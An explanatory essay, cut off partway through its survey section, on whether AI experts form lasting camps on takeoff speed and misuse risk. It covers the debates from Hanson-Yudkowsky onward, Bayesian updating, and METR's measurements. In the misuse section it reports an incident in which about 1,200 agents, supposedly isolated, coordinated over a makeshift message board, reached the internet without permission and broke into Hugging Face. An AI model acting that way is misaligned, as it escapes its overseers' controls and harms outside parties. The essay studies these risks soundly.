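# Expert camps on AI takeoff speed and misuse risk: how they form and whether they last

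## The two disputes and the possible reasons they persist

Experts on artificial intelligence (AI) disagree about how quickly the technology could surpass human abilities, and about how much harm people will deliberately do with it. Both questions matter for policy. For example, a government can wait for evidence before acting if it expects years of warning, but not if it expects only months. Journalists and researchers often describe the experts as belonging to camps, which implies that the same people disagree in the same way on many questions, and continue to do so for years. That description could be wrong, because experts' views might form a continuous range without distinct groups, or experts might change their minds too often for any groups to last.

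### How fast AI would improve

Experts dispute the speed of takeoff, the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. Those who expect takeoff to last months or a few years usually expect an intelligence explosion, a feedback loop in which AI improves AI research, which produces better AI, at a rising pace. The mathematician I. J. Good speculated about such a loop in the 1960s. It has since become a practical question because, as Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) point out in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, AI systems now write most of the code inside the companies that build them.

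In their account, a company trains a model that can do research tasks, sets many copies of it to work, and uses what they discover to train a better model, which does more of the tasks, and faster. If AI reaches expert level in research at today's running costs, one leading developer's computing power could support the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers. Such companies now employ thousands. The argument depends on software because a company can use an improved model almost at once, whereas better chips take years of manufacturing and construction.

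Several frictions would slow this loop. Easy discoveries run out, experiments need computing power, and training needs data. Some research tasks may resist automation, and a large training run can take three months or more however good the researchers are. Whether progress can still accelerate as easy discoveries run out depends on what Chan and colleagues call the returns to research effort, or r, which compares how fast the automated workforce grows with how fast further improvements get harder to find. If r is below 1, progress slows over time. At exactly 1 it holds its pace, and above 1 it accelerates for as long as r stays there. Chan and colleagues cite estimates by Ho and Whitfill, from historical data on three subfields of AI research, with central values between 1.2 and 1.9. At those values, the pace of progress would rise tenfold in about a year and a half, and a year's worth of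 today's progress would then take about five weeks.

That calculation makes the large assumption that there is no other bottleneck. Chan and colleagues concede that a software-driven explosion looks impossible if research experiments need proportionally more computing power as the largest models grow. They also concede that nobody has the data to settle whether experiments do need more.

The futurist Ramez Naam argues in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026) that the same loop falls below the threshold. On Naam's reading of the best current data, it would have to be roughly five to ten times stronger to sustain itself, let alone run away. Naam still expects AI to improve faster than nearly any other technology has, and admits that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated it. So two informed parties, both working from measurements of AI progress and both asking for better ones,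 reach opposite conclusions about whether the loop is strong enough to cause an explosion.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, the Princeton computer scientists who write the newsletter AI as Normal Technology, raise a different objection. They reject fast takeoff, but their main argument would hold even if AI did learn to improve itself. They argue that a technology's benefits and risks arrive when people deploy it, and that workflows, regulation and institutional habits limit deployment in ways that no improvement in the technology's design can remove. In *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn't All That Revolutionary* (2026), a conversation with the political scientist Yascha Mounk, Narayanan said he expected AI's large effects to unfold over decades. Chan and colleagues, by contrast, think years of advances in AI could arrive within months.

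They also concern slightly different things. Chan and colleagues measure the pace of AI research, and Narayanan measures effects on the world. A person could expect both superhuman software next year and hospitals and courts that look much the same ten years later. Definitions in this field shift between the two measures. Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* recounts that Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, defined slow takeoff as economic output doubling over four years before it first doubles in one. Two respondents with identical beliefs could therefore give opposite answers to a survey question about "fast takeoff" if one was thinking of AI research and the other of the economy. Some apparent disagreement may come only from this difference in definition, which is a reason to check the exact wording of every survey.

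### How much harm people will do with it

Misuse risk is the risk that people deliberately use AI to cause serious harm, for example with biological weapons or cyberattacks. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, one of the leading AI companies, gives the worried view in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026). Amodei argues that few people so far have had both the desire to kill a great many people and the training to do it, and that a powerful AI model for rent would supply the training. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* quotes Amodei's fear that, among a large number of "malicious (but otherwise average) people", one would sooner or later act if killing millions became easy.

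Abi Olvera, in *To Forecast AI's Impact on Biosecurity, We Asked*, interviewed biosecurity professionals with decades of laboratory experience and reached the calmer conclusion that bioweapons are hard to make and, for most purposes, bad weapons. An attacker cannot aim a virus or choose when it spreads, and cannot protect friends from it without a vaccination programme that would reveal the plan. A bomb or a gun is cheaper and more predictable. Olvera grants that AI makes parts of the biological work easier, but it also makes bombs, chemical weapons and cyberattacks easier, so it does not yet change which weapon a rational attacker would choose.

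Kapoor and Narayanan are also less alarmed, but their reason has more to do with defence. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026), they argue that a biological attack still requires many steps after the attacker has the information, such as buying materials, getting access to specialised equipment and gaining the practical skill to use it. Society can guard those steps now, for instance by screening orders for synthetic DNA, whatever AI models become able to explain. They do not think these safeguards will appear by themselves, and they expect schools, hospitals and power grids to face real danger from AI-assisted hacking in the meantime.

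Nobody in this exchange denies that AI lowers some barriers. The dispute is over how much the remaining barriers hold back an attacker and how long they will last.

Misuse risk comes from people who use AI to cause harm, whereas misalignment risk is the risk that an AI system itself pursues goals its developers did not intend. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists cyberattacks and biological weapons under malicious use, and puts loss of control under malfunctions, together with ordinary unreliability. Chan and colleagues describe an incident that shows why the type of damage is a poor guide to which risk is involved. OpenAI had set roughly 1,200 AI agents (models that act on their own over many steps) to work on cybersecurity tests, each supposedly isolated from the rest. The agents coordinated over a makeshift message board, got onto the internet without permission and broke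 into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. This cyberattack belongs under misalignment because no person wanted it, but it would have been misuse if a criminal had directed the same agents at the same target.

The remedies also differ. Screening DNA orders doesn't change an AI system's goals, though it might stop a misaligned system from ordering a pathogen. A single estimate of the chance of catastrophe "from AI" combines the two risks, so two experts who both answer 10% may fear quite different events.

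People who agree about takeoff can also disagree about misuse, although the subjects are related. A fast takeoff would leave less time to build defences, and Chan and colleagues worry that models with dangerous biological skills could arrive before adequate safeguards. But the journalist Derek Thompson, to whom Kapoor and Narayanan were replying, accepts their case that AI will change the labour market slowly and rejects their relative calm about cyberattacks and biology. These positions are consistent because companies, unlike attackers, have to reorganise before AI raises their output. Kapoor and Narayanan make this point themselves, and say that they rely on different arguments for the two conclusions. Thompson is one writer, and slow effects on jobs are related to slow takeoff but not the same thing. His example shows that the combination is possible, but only a survey could establish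 how common it is among experts.

### What would make a group of experts a camp

A camp is a group whose members agree on several linked questions, differ from outsiders on them, and stay that way over time. Each of these three conditions can be tested, and a group can fail any one of them while meeting the other two.

If experts form camps, knowing an expert's answer to one question should help predict their answer to another. Some answers go together simply because one supports the other. Anyone who thinks AI will soon run research without human help has an obvious reason to expect a shorter takeoff, so finding those two opinions together is weak evidence of a camp. A link between views on takeoff speed and on the difficulty of growing a virus would be much stronger evidence, because neither answer implies the other. Narayanan and Kapoor write that assumptions, vocabulary, interpretations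 of evidence and predictions reinforce one another within a worldview, and that anyone who mixes their view with that of *AI 2027*, a well-known scenario of rapid takeoff, risks contradicting themselves. But in the same guide they allow that a reader can coherently accept their economic argument and doubt their argument about safety. Even if two positions have no sensible middle ground, experts may not fully hold either one, since people can be inconsistent or undecided.

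Experts' answers can be linked even if their views form a smooth spectrum, just as taller people weigh more on average without people falling into two distinct sizes. For there to be camps, experts must also cluster at separate positions with few people in between. This is hard to check because whether answers look clustered depends on the scale. On an ordinary percentage chart, answers of 0.1% and 1% nearly overlap, but their odds differ by a factor of about ten, as do the odds for 9% and 50%. An apparent cluster of sceptics may therefore contain people who disagree with each other as much as some of them disagree with the more worried experts. The choice of participants can also create clusters. A researcher who invites only people with extreme views will find two groups with no one in between, even if many experts hold moderate views.

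The remaining mark, persistence, is about whether individuals keep their views. Suppose that 30% of experts expect a fast takeoff in one year's survey and 30% expect it two years later. The same people may have held firm, or half of them may have changed their minds while an equal number of sceptics changed in the other direction. Repeated surveys of new samples cannot distinguish these cases. Doing so requires a panel, which is a repeated survey of the same people. Even in a panel, someone who makes a fresh guess each time will look like someone who keeps changing their mind.

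Experts' opinions on different questions might therefore be linked without the experts forming distinct groups, which is a spectrum. Experts might also form groups on one isolated question, which is an ordinary disagreement. If they form groups across many questions but drift between them from year to year, they are following fashions.

### Five explanations of lasting disagreement

The disagreement may persist because the experts started from different priors. A prior is the probability a person gives a claim before seeing a particular piece of evidence, and it often comes from a choice of comparison. Narayanan reasons from electricity and the industrial revolutions, which transformed economies slowly. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, whose argument appears in Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?* (2026), compares AI research with mathematics, where AI went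 from failing at simple addition to solving one of the field's most famous problems within about three years. Both comparisons use real history, but they lead to very different starting points for a process that has no exact precedent. Olvera finds a similar difference in biology, where AI risk researchers begin from the ways AI could help to build a weapon and biosecurity practitioners begin from the steps that limit anyone who tries.

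Experts may also interpret the same evidence differently. The likelihood ratio measures how much more probable a piece of evidence is if a claim is true than if it is false, and evidence with a ratio of 1 should change nobody's mind. After being disappointed by OpenAI's GPT-5 in 2025, many people seem to have moved towards Narayanan and Kapoor's position, but Narayanan and Kapoor told them this was a mistake. Their theory predicts slow effects even if models improve rapidly, so for them a weak release and a strong release both have a likelihood ratio near 1.

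A laboratory trial gives a sharper example. It measured uplift, meaning how much AI help improves a person's success at a task. The non-profit Active Site gave 153 people with minimal experience in biology a set of tasks relevant to producing a virus. Four of those with AI help completed the core tasks, against five of those who had only the internet, as Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* reported. One reading is that hands-on skill is the real barrier, so better chatbots will not change much. But Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, reviewed the participants' transcripts and found that the models had often given them wrong advice. They conclude that missing hands-on skill was not the only obstacle, and that a newer model can correct bad advice. People who hold these two readings accept the trial's result but disagree about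 what it implies for the next model.

Sometimes the camps have seen different evidence. Chan and colleagues observe that much of the data needed to judge an intelligence explosion exists only inside the companies that are automating their research. For example, the economics writer Noah Smith reports in Noahpinion that the evaluation group METR studied Anthropic's internal progress and guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of a recent acceleration. METR relied on data that are not public, so outsiders have to decide how far to trust the figure. Private experience can have the same effect. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, interviewed 25 researchers, and one who had worked at a leading AI company attributed the confidence there to having seen first-hand how fast things had moved. In biology the sceptics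 may have the advantage, since Olvera's practitioners have decades of laboratory experience that an AI researcher is unlikely to share.

A fourth possibility is that people's existing beliefs influence where they choose to work. Interviewees at AI companies told Field and colleagues that "deep believers" often leave universities to join these companies. If so, companies and universities could come to differ in opinion, and each could become fairly uniform, without anybody changing their mind.

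Workplaces may also influence what people believe, or at least what they say they believe, through incentives and deference. Some sceptics among Field and colleagues' interviewees pointed out that AI companies depend on investors and so gain from exaggeration. People in universities face pressure too. One doctoral student said that those who raise the possibility of an intelligence explosion risk being derided as crackpots. Deference can be sensible, since someone with no time to learn virology may do well to adopt the opinion of a colleague who has. But the opinions are then no longer independent, so a survey of twenty people who all follow one colleague counts the same judgement twenty times.

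Each explanation makes predictions that could fail.

| Explanation | What it predicts | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Different priors | Shared evidence moves both sides in the same direction and by the same factor in odds | The two sides move in opposite directions on the same evidence |
| Different readings of the same evidence | The sides agree on what happened and disagree on how much it matters | The sides agree in advance on what each possible result would mean, and remain as far apart as before |
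| Access to different evidence | The gap narrows when private data become public | The gap stays the same after both sides have studied the same data |
| Selection into like-minded workplaces | People hold their views before they take the job and keep them after they leave | Newcomers arrive with mixed views and come to agree with their colleagues |
| Incentives or deference to peers | Views change with the employer or with respected colleagues; public and anonymous answers may differ | Views survive a change of employer and colleagues, and anonymous answers match public ones |

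The most common finding in this area is that opinions differ by workplace, which fits at least three rows of the table. Company researchers might know things that outsiders do not, they might have joined because they already held the opinion, or they might have picked it up from colleagues. These explanations can also reinforce one another. Someone with a high prior may take a job because of it, see private evidence there, and interpret that evidence the same way as colleagues with the same background.

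### Why a gap can widen when nobody ignores the evidence

When two sides have argued for years and remain far apart, it is tempting to conclude that at least one of them is not listening. The arithmetic of belief does not support that inference. Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, is simplest in terms of odds. The odds of a claim with probability p are p / (1 − p), so a probability of 25% corresponds to odds of 1 to 3. The rule is then a single multiplication:

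new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

A sceptical expert might put the probability that AI will cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning human extinction or a collapse from which humanity does not recover, at 0.1%, while a worried expert puts it at 25%. Two groups in a 2023 experiment by the Forecasting Research Institute began at those medians and ended at 0.12% and 20%. Suppose both experts now learn of an alarming event and agree that it is five times as probable if the catastrophe will happen as if it won't. The sceptical expert's odds would rise from 1:999 to 5:999, a probability of about 0.5%. The worried expert's odds would rise from 1:3 to 5:3, a probability of 62.5%.

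The gap between the two experts has grown from about 25 percentage points to 62, even though both used the same evidence, gave it the same weight and followed the rule exactly. Measured in odds, their disagreement has not changed. The worried expert's odds were 333 times the sceptic's before the event and still are. Statisticians often take the logarithm of the odds, which turns the multiplication into addition. Each expert's log-odds rise by 1.61, the natural logarithm of 5, so the distance between them stays at 5.81.

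More evidence of the same strength, each piece independent of the last, would go on widening the gap in percentage points before it closed:

| Pieces of evidence | Sceptical expert | Worried expert | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | 25% | 25 |
| 1 | 0.5% | 62.5% | 62 |
| 2 | 2.4% | 89.3% | 87 |
| 3 | 11.1% | 97.7% | 87 |
| 4 | 38.5% | 99.5% | 61 |
| 5 | 75.8% | 99.9% | 24 |

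The sceptic needs to see five such events before thinking the catastrophe more likely than not, and by then the gap has only shrunk back to about its original size. Different priors do eventually converge if evidence keeps coming, both sides agree on what it means, and neither started with odds of exactly zero, which no evidence can raise. For a one-off event such as takeoff, that much strong evidence may not arrive until the question is already settled. The rule also doesn't specify a starting prior, so an expert who starts from a foolish one can update flawlessly and still be left with a foolish opinion.

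Reassuring news instead narrows the gap between the percentages. With a likelihood ratio of one fifth, the experts would fall from 0.1% and 25% to about 0.02% and 6.25%, reducing the gap from about 25 points to 6. Their odds would still differ by a factor of 333, and neither would have persuaded the other of anything, but an observer might credit the discussion with bringing the two sides together.

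A persistent gap does not by itself show whether everyone took the evidence into account. Suppose the sceptic had dismissed the alarming event and stayed at 0.1% while the worried expert moved to 62.5%. The gap would be 62.4 points instead of 62.0, a difference that no survey would detect, although in log-odds the distance would have grown from 5.81 to 7.42. If a study reports only the gap in percentage points, readers cannot tell whether the sceptic weighed the evidence correctly or ignored it.

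## The written debate over takeoff speed since 2008

Published arguments are the oldest evidence about the supposed camps, and they record who held which view, when, and for what stated reasons. The best-known exchanges over takeoff speed run from 2008 to 2026, and most participants' views changed little over that time. The texts suggest this is because both sides expected nearly the same events for most of the period, though stubbornness could also explain it.

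### Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2008

In late 2008 the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky argued on a blog about whether an AI could improve itself so quickly that it left the rest of the world behind. They called this "foom", and their posts make up most of *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013).

Yudkowsky argued from evolution that natural selection had improved human brains, and people had used them to invent farming, writing and science, but could not redesign the brains themselves. An AI that could rewrite its own code would not have this limit. Yudkowsky compared the change to reinvesting the interest on a bond, which turns steady growth into exponential growth. He argued that such an AI should either run out of improvements quickly or improve explosively, because a gentle takeoff would need diminishing returns of exactly the right strength. He also pointed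 out that chimpanzees share about 95% of their DNA with humans and have brains a quarter of the size, yet four chimpanzees cannot do the work of one person. A modest change in design might therefore greatly increase ability.

In one illustration of the loop, Yudkowsky supposes that chip engineers double the speed of computers every 18 months, and that the engineers are themselves software running on those computers. After the first doubling they think twice as fast, so the next takes nine months, and the one after that four and a half. If speed rises in steps like these, infinitely many doublings fit into 36 months. If t is calendar time and y is the total time the engineers have experienced, then dy/dt = e^y. The solution is y = −ln(C − t), which goes to infinity as t approaches the constant C. He knew that physical limits would intervene, and offered the model only to show how reinvestment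 affects a growth curve.

Hanson argued from economic growth that dozens of factors in a real economy speed one another up, and the result is usually ordinary exponential growth. He objected that a model with only two of these factors and no diminishing returns can easily predict infinite growth, so it is weak evidence about whether the real feedback loop is strong enough to cause explosive growth.

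Hanson's test case was Douglas Engelbart, who in the 1960s led a team that built computer tools to help it build better tools. The team produced the mouse and an early hypertext system, but it lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and never became radically productive. Hanson thought it fell short because useful tools need thousands of small insights from a large community. AI as a whole might therefore improve very fast without any one project pulling far ahead. Twenty deep insights that each doubled an AI's power would multiply it by about a million, but Hanson thought even that would be nowhere near enough for one project to take over the world.

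Hanson also checked Yudkowsky's account against history. If the design of the mind matters most, the arrival of human culture should have raised growth far more than farming or industry did, but the three increases looked similar in size to him.

Neither Hanson nor Yudkowsky persuaded the other, and towards the end Yudkowsky wondered whether they had given their real reasons. Hanson had said he rejected Yudkowsky's concepts because nobody had tried them on familiar problems. Yudkowsky thought the same was true of Hanson's model of machine intelligence, and suspected that his real objection was different, perhaps a dislike of the idea of one AI ruling the world. Hanson remarked that a theory of progress through deep insights is flattering to people who hope to be the next Einstein.

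Opponents are poor judges of each other's motives, but Yudkowsky also had trouble identifying his own reasons. He described an exhausting walk spent trying to work out why he held one of his beliefs, so a reader cannot assume that the arguments he published are what convinced him.

### Christiano's four-year test

Hanson expected the first human-like AIs to be copies of human brains running on computers, which has come to look less likely as machine learning has advanced. Paul Christiano restated the gradualist case without that assumption in a 2018 essay, "Takeoff speeds". He defined a slow takeoff as one in which world output doubles over four full years before it first doubles in one. This means growth must average about 19% a year for four years before any year of 100% growth.

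Christiano reasoned from the history of technology, in which a cruder but already useful version of an invention usually comes first. Before anyone builds an extremely intelligent AI, he argued, someone will build a slightly worse one that is nearly as valuable, and investors will have good reason to fund it. If a developer can raise a given sum to train an AI that could take over the world, someone could have raised half as much six months earlier to train a less capable one that would still transform the world, and profited in the meantime.

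He also answered the argument from chimpanzees. Evolution was not selecting them for science or engineering, he argued, so a small change could release much unused ability. AI developers select for usefulness at every step and would not pass up such gains.

Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) argued over the essay, first in Yudkowsky's section-by-section reply and then live in a chat room. Yudkowsky agreed that cruder versions would exist but denied that their effects would be proportionate. He gave the example of a nuclear reactor, where a chain reaction dies away if each fission triggers 0.999 further fissions on average and grows if it triggers 1.001. He also argued that no cryptocurrency with 95% of Bitcoin's ideas had a tenth of its transactions a year earlier. He expected regulation to keep useful but limited AI out of most of the economy, so that world output would grow by about 5% a year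 until an AI killed everyone, and Christiano's four-year doubling would never happen.

Christiano replied that years before any AI could undergo an intelligence explosion in a day, an earlier AI would be able to do so in a month, and its explosion would come first. He attributed sudden jumps such as AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, to a large laboratory entering a field previously occupied by individual programmers. He expected few such openings to remain once companies were investing hundreds of billions of dollars. He said that a leap in research spending from $100 billion in total to $1 trillion in a single year would move him towards Yudkowsky's view.

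Christiano and Yudkowsky spent much of the conversation looking for something to bet on. They considered Codex, an early AI coding assistant. Christiano expected its value to grow steadily, while Yudkowsky said that neither stagnation nor a massive leap would surprise him. Christiano complained that the disagreement "doesn't seem to lead to many prediction differences in advance", and three months passed before they found a modest difference, about when AI would win the International Mathematical Olympiad.

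That difficulty helps to explain why neither man changed his mind. If two theories agree about almost everything before the final stage, almost nothing that happens before it favors one over the other. Both men could weigh the same events correctly for years and keep their original opinions. They could also read the same record in opposite ways. Yudkowsky thought that events from 2015 to 2020 had gone even further in his direction than he had expected, while Christiano thought that predictions based on Yudkowsky's views had been "much more wrong than right" over the same years.

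### How slow is "slow"?

AI Impacts, a research group, compares Christiano's test with an older scale from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014). Bostrom called a takeoff slow if it took decades or centuries, moderate if it took months or years, and fast if it took minutes to days. Christiano's slow takeoff could be over within a few years, which would make it moderate on Bostrom's scale. "Slow" therefore now covers faster change than it did in 2014.

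The gradualists' vocabulary has changed more than their expectations. In 2008 Hanson already thought that historical trends pointed to a transition lasting several years, after which the world economy would grow a hundred to a thousand times faster. If it had doubled every 16 years before the transition, as Yudkowsky assumed, it would then double every six days to two months. Hanson himself guessed a week to a month. He doubted only that one project would race ahead of all the others.

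Christiano's test can also classify a takeoff as slow when AI's share of the economy grows very quickly. *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast* considers an economy in which AI can fully replace human workers. Human output stays at 1 while AI's output triples every year. The economy first doubles within one year when AI's output rises from 1 to 3, taking the total from 2 to 4. Four years before that year began, AI's output was 1/81 and the total was 1.01. The economy had not quite doubled over those four years, so the takeoff narrowly counts as fast. If AI's output instead multiplies by 2.9 each year, the takeoff counts as slow, although AI's share of the economy rises from under 2% to more than half in the four years before the first one-year doubling.

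In the 2021 conversation, Christiano sketched a scenario in which AI would at some point double the speed of research across the whole field, then perhaps double it again in six months, and again in three. Yudkowsky's imaginary chip engineers followed the same pattern, with each doubling taking half as long as the last. So both men described an intelligence explosion. Their crux, the question whose answer would change their view of the larger debate, was whether weaker AI would transform the world first.

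Other authors define takeoff speed without reference to the economy. In his report for Open Philanthropy, Tom Davidson defines it as the time between AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks and AI that could automate all of them.

In February 2026, the Hyperdimensional newsletter essay *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* treated AI as a "normal exponentially self-improving technology" and called this the bearish scenario. Arvind Narayanan still holds to the older meaning of "normal" and expects AI's large effects to take decades.

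### "AI 2027" and "AI as Normal Technology"

Both works appeared in April 2025. *AI 2027*, a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen and others, forecasts continuous progress that speeds up sharply once AI automates AI research. This combines Christiano's smooth curve with a pace closer to Yudkowsky's. One co-author, Scott Alexander, wrote on his blog Astral Codex Ten in 2022 that Christiano had convinced him not to put much weight on the chimpanzee comparison. He could keep that view and still help write a scenario about a very rapid takeoff, because progress can be both smooth and fast.

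The opposing essay, the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, presents Narayanan and Kapoor's argument that deployment limits AI's effects, using electricity and the internet as models. The argument is based on a theory of how innovations spread. In slides of the same title, Narayanan distinguishes the invention of a method from the products companies build with it, the early users who adopt them, and the later stage when people adapt how they work.

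The *AI 2027* team replied in AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, which disputes six of the essay's theses. Two directly concern takeoff, claiming that advanced AI will spread slowly and that AI progress has strict speed limits. The rest concern whether superintelligence is possible or meaningful, whether people can control AI without giving it the right goals, and which risks deserve preparation now. The two teams therefore disagree on many questions at once, as members of opposing camps would, but we can't tell from two teams whether other experts' views on these questions group together in the same way.

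In November 2025, members of both teams published a joint essay in Asterisk, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*. It grew out of a two-day workshop in July, where some of them looked for strong disagreements about the near term and were surprised to find none. They agreed that AI would remain a normal technology until strong AGI arrived, by which they meant systems that can do virtually everything the best humans can, faster and more cheaply. If such systems arrived within ten years, even Narayanan and Kapoor would not call the result normal.

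All of them thought that AI might match or beat experts on most existing benchmarks by 2027 or 2028 and still be unable to book a flight reliably on an ordinary website at the end of 2029. Narayanan and Kapoor do not think a high benchmark score means a job is easy to automate, and they expect people to outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least 50 years. *AI 2027* accepts a gap between scores and usefulness but treats it as smaller.

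Both sides expected that in early 2029 AI would still be unable to make new scientific discoveries independently, but by late 2026 it had solved one of the most famous problems in mathematics. If mathematics counts as science, both sides underestimated AI, and the error favours neither of them.

*AI 2027* predicts an intelligence explosion once AI can do AI research. Narayanan and Kapoor instead expect bottlenecks, such as a shortage of real-world data. They doubt that anyone can build strong AGI inside a laboratory, because it would have to learn from real-world use, at the pace that use allows. In a passage that the joint essay quotes, they acknowledge that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if AI achieves recursive self-improvement, in which each system builds a better successor.

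### Who changed their minds

The best-known reversals came in 2023. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind modern AI, left Google that May and told The New York Times that he no longer thought AI smarter than people was 30 to 50 years away or more. One reason he gave was that many copies of a digital model can share what each has learned, which people can do only slowly. Yoshua Bengio, another pioneer, had expected human-level AI to take decades or more. After ChatGPT showed how well a machine could handle language, he shortened his estimate to between 5 and 20 years.

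Both men changed their minds about when AI would match people, a separate question from how quickly it would improve after that. Someone can come to expect human-level AI thirty years sooner and still expect a gradual takeoff. Hinton's point about shared learning is relevant to both questions, but the announcements are weak evidence that either man joined a camp on takeoff speed.

The debaters have changed less. Yudkowsky admitted in 2021 that he had been wrong about the preceding years, but he thought his error was expecting too little of what he was predicting, so the admission strengthened his position. Hanson debated him again in person in 2011, and in 2014 was still writing that he did not understand the case for foom. Narayanan and Kapoor have also held firm. The 2026 essays they list in *At a glance* include one arguing that AI hasn't replaced software engineers and won't, and another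 arguing that AI agents cannot yet do open-ended AI research.

The *AI 2027* authors have moved a little in the opposite direction from Hinton and Bengio. By November 2025 they had pushed back their expected dates for strong AGI. In 2026 they also made the takeoff in their model somewhat slower, after noticing that the model had left out the time a company needs to train a new AI before it can benefit from a discovery. This second revision was about takeoff itself, and it went against the view that had made them well known.

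Readers of the debate may change their minds more easily than the people writing in it. Astral Codex Ten reported that after the 2021 exchange, the probability of a slow takeoff, by Christiano's test, fell by about four points to 69% on the forecasting site Metaculus. In a small survey on a scale from 1 (strongly Christiano) to 9 (strongly Yudkowsky), the median answer moved from 5 to 7. The participants were volunteers interested enough to follow a long, technical argument, so the figures are weak evidence about experts in general. Christiano himself put the probability of a fast takeoff at about one in three, which is much less certain than his reputation as the leading gradualist suggests.

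The published record is a biased sample of expert opinion. Editors and readers look for people with clear positions, and an expert who thinks the evidence is balanced has less reason to write a long essay. Experts who drop a view may stop writing about it, which makes persistence look more common than it is. A famous scientist who publicly reverses a view makes the news, which has the opposite effect. Nobody can therefore estimate from these texts how often experts change their minds.

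### Measurements of AI doing AI research

In 2026 AI companies began to publish figures on the stage where the theories differ. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did from 2021 to 2025, and says that fully self-improving AI has not arrived and is not inevitable. In September Anthropic used ratings from its own models to estimate that its AI system Claude led 26% of its AI research and development work in August under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. These figures measure how much work AI does, but AI could do most of the work without speeding up progress.

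Narayanan made that objection in his reply to Anthropic's September figures. He argued that people can delegate a task to AI without automating it, automate tasks without automating the whole process, and automate the process without speeding up progress. Progress can also speed up without becoming an explosion. He cited software engineering as a precedent, because many teams already let AI write nearly all their code but ship new software only moderately faster. He predicted that automating every task in most cognitive jobs would cause no sudden jump, because people would still do the essential work that falls between tasks and that nobody can specify precisely.

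He also chose not to rely on his own group's finding that AI agents lack creativity and judgement in open-ended research, because the agents might soon overcome those limits. This makes his argument more robust, but it also means that only faster progress could refute it, not better models.

Two months later, the evaluation group METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast in October 2026 as between March 2024 and October 2025, according to Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron* (2026). Salvaggio's *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) notes that METR attributed an estimated 80% of this acceleration to AI, "with substantial uncertainty". On a simple reading, the pace would have risen to about 1.2 times its old level without AI, instead of 2, so AI made progress roughly 1.7 times as fast as it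 would otherwise have been.

METR's finding is close to the first step in Christiano's sketch, in which AI doubles the speed of research, although he meant the whole field and METR studied one company. In 2021 he had predicted that AI would automate AI research gradually, before any catastrophe. Yudkowsky was wary of committing himself before he understood what Christiano meant by this, but said that AI doing all of the research sounded like something that would happen only after the end of the world. If METR is right, events so far have been closer to Christiano's prediction than to Yudkowsky's. They do not refute Yudkowsky, who always allowed for precursors and expected the jump to come after them. Christiano's sketch suggests looking next for a further doubling, which would take about six months if his illustrative numbers are right.

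The result fits Narayanan's view less well, because a doubled pace is more than the moderate gain he describes in software. But METR measured well-specified tasks, the kind he expects AI to take over. A similar acceleration in work that nobody can specify in advance would be stronger evidence against his view.

The *AI 2027* team gave such measurements a larger role. It had based its forecasts on the length of the coding tasks that AI could complete, and in 2026 it came to prefer estimates of how much AI speeds up programmers at AI companies. Surveys of Anthropic's staff put that speedup at four times. Although this number favoured the team's side, it too used lower figures, because it suspected that employees overestimate the speedup.

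Some commentators attribute the other side's view to its motives. Salvaggio points out that Anthropic commissioned METR's report and was about to sell shares to the public. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a 2026 reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, suggests that their essay remains popular mainly because people want it to be true. Even if these suspicions are correct, they don't settle whether AI has doubled the pace of research.

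METR's finding divided people who work on AI. Hyperdimensional, whose author works at OpenAI, reports that some prominent members of the AI safety community said the finding made them feel physically ill. David Holtz of OpenAI and Seb Krier of Google DeepMind were among the more sceptical. The sceptics objected that the public report lacked rigour, and that Anthropic's spending on computing power had grown even faster than its models' abilities. If computing power explains most of the acceleration, METR credited AI with too much of it. The public report omits the evidence METR had found most useful, which Anthropic redacted on the grounds that it might help competitors.

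## Surveys: do expert opinions fall into separate groups?

Most AI experts have never published an essay on takeoff or misuse. Surveys reach some of them and can show how many hold views between the well-known positions. If experts fall into separate camps, few should hold these intermediate views.

Experts already disagreed about machine takeover in the early 1970s, when the British AI researcher Donald Michie polled 67 computer scientists in Britain and the United States. *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reports that about half of those who answered a question about intelligent machines ultimately taking over human affairs called the risk "negligible". Most of the others called it "substantial", and a few chose "overwhelming".

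That was about fifty years before ChatGPT, so the disagreement can't depend entirely on how people interpret modern AI models. But the poll is poor evidence of camps. Respondents chose from a short list of words, so they were bound to fall into a few groups, and two people who put the risk at 3% and 6% might have chosen different words. Yes-or-no questions have the same defect, because they produce two groups even when opinion varies smoothly. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues) cites a 2022 survey of researchers in computational linguistics in which 36% agreed that AI could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war, and 64% disagreed.

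### Field's two worldviews

Field (2025) makes the most direct claim that AI experts form two groups, in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*. Field emailed about 1,090 people and received 111 responses. Most of those emailed had written papers for NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, while about 100 were doctoral students and about 20 were Field's LinkedIn contacts. Most of the safety researchers who replied came from a single fellowship programme.

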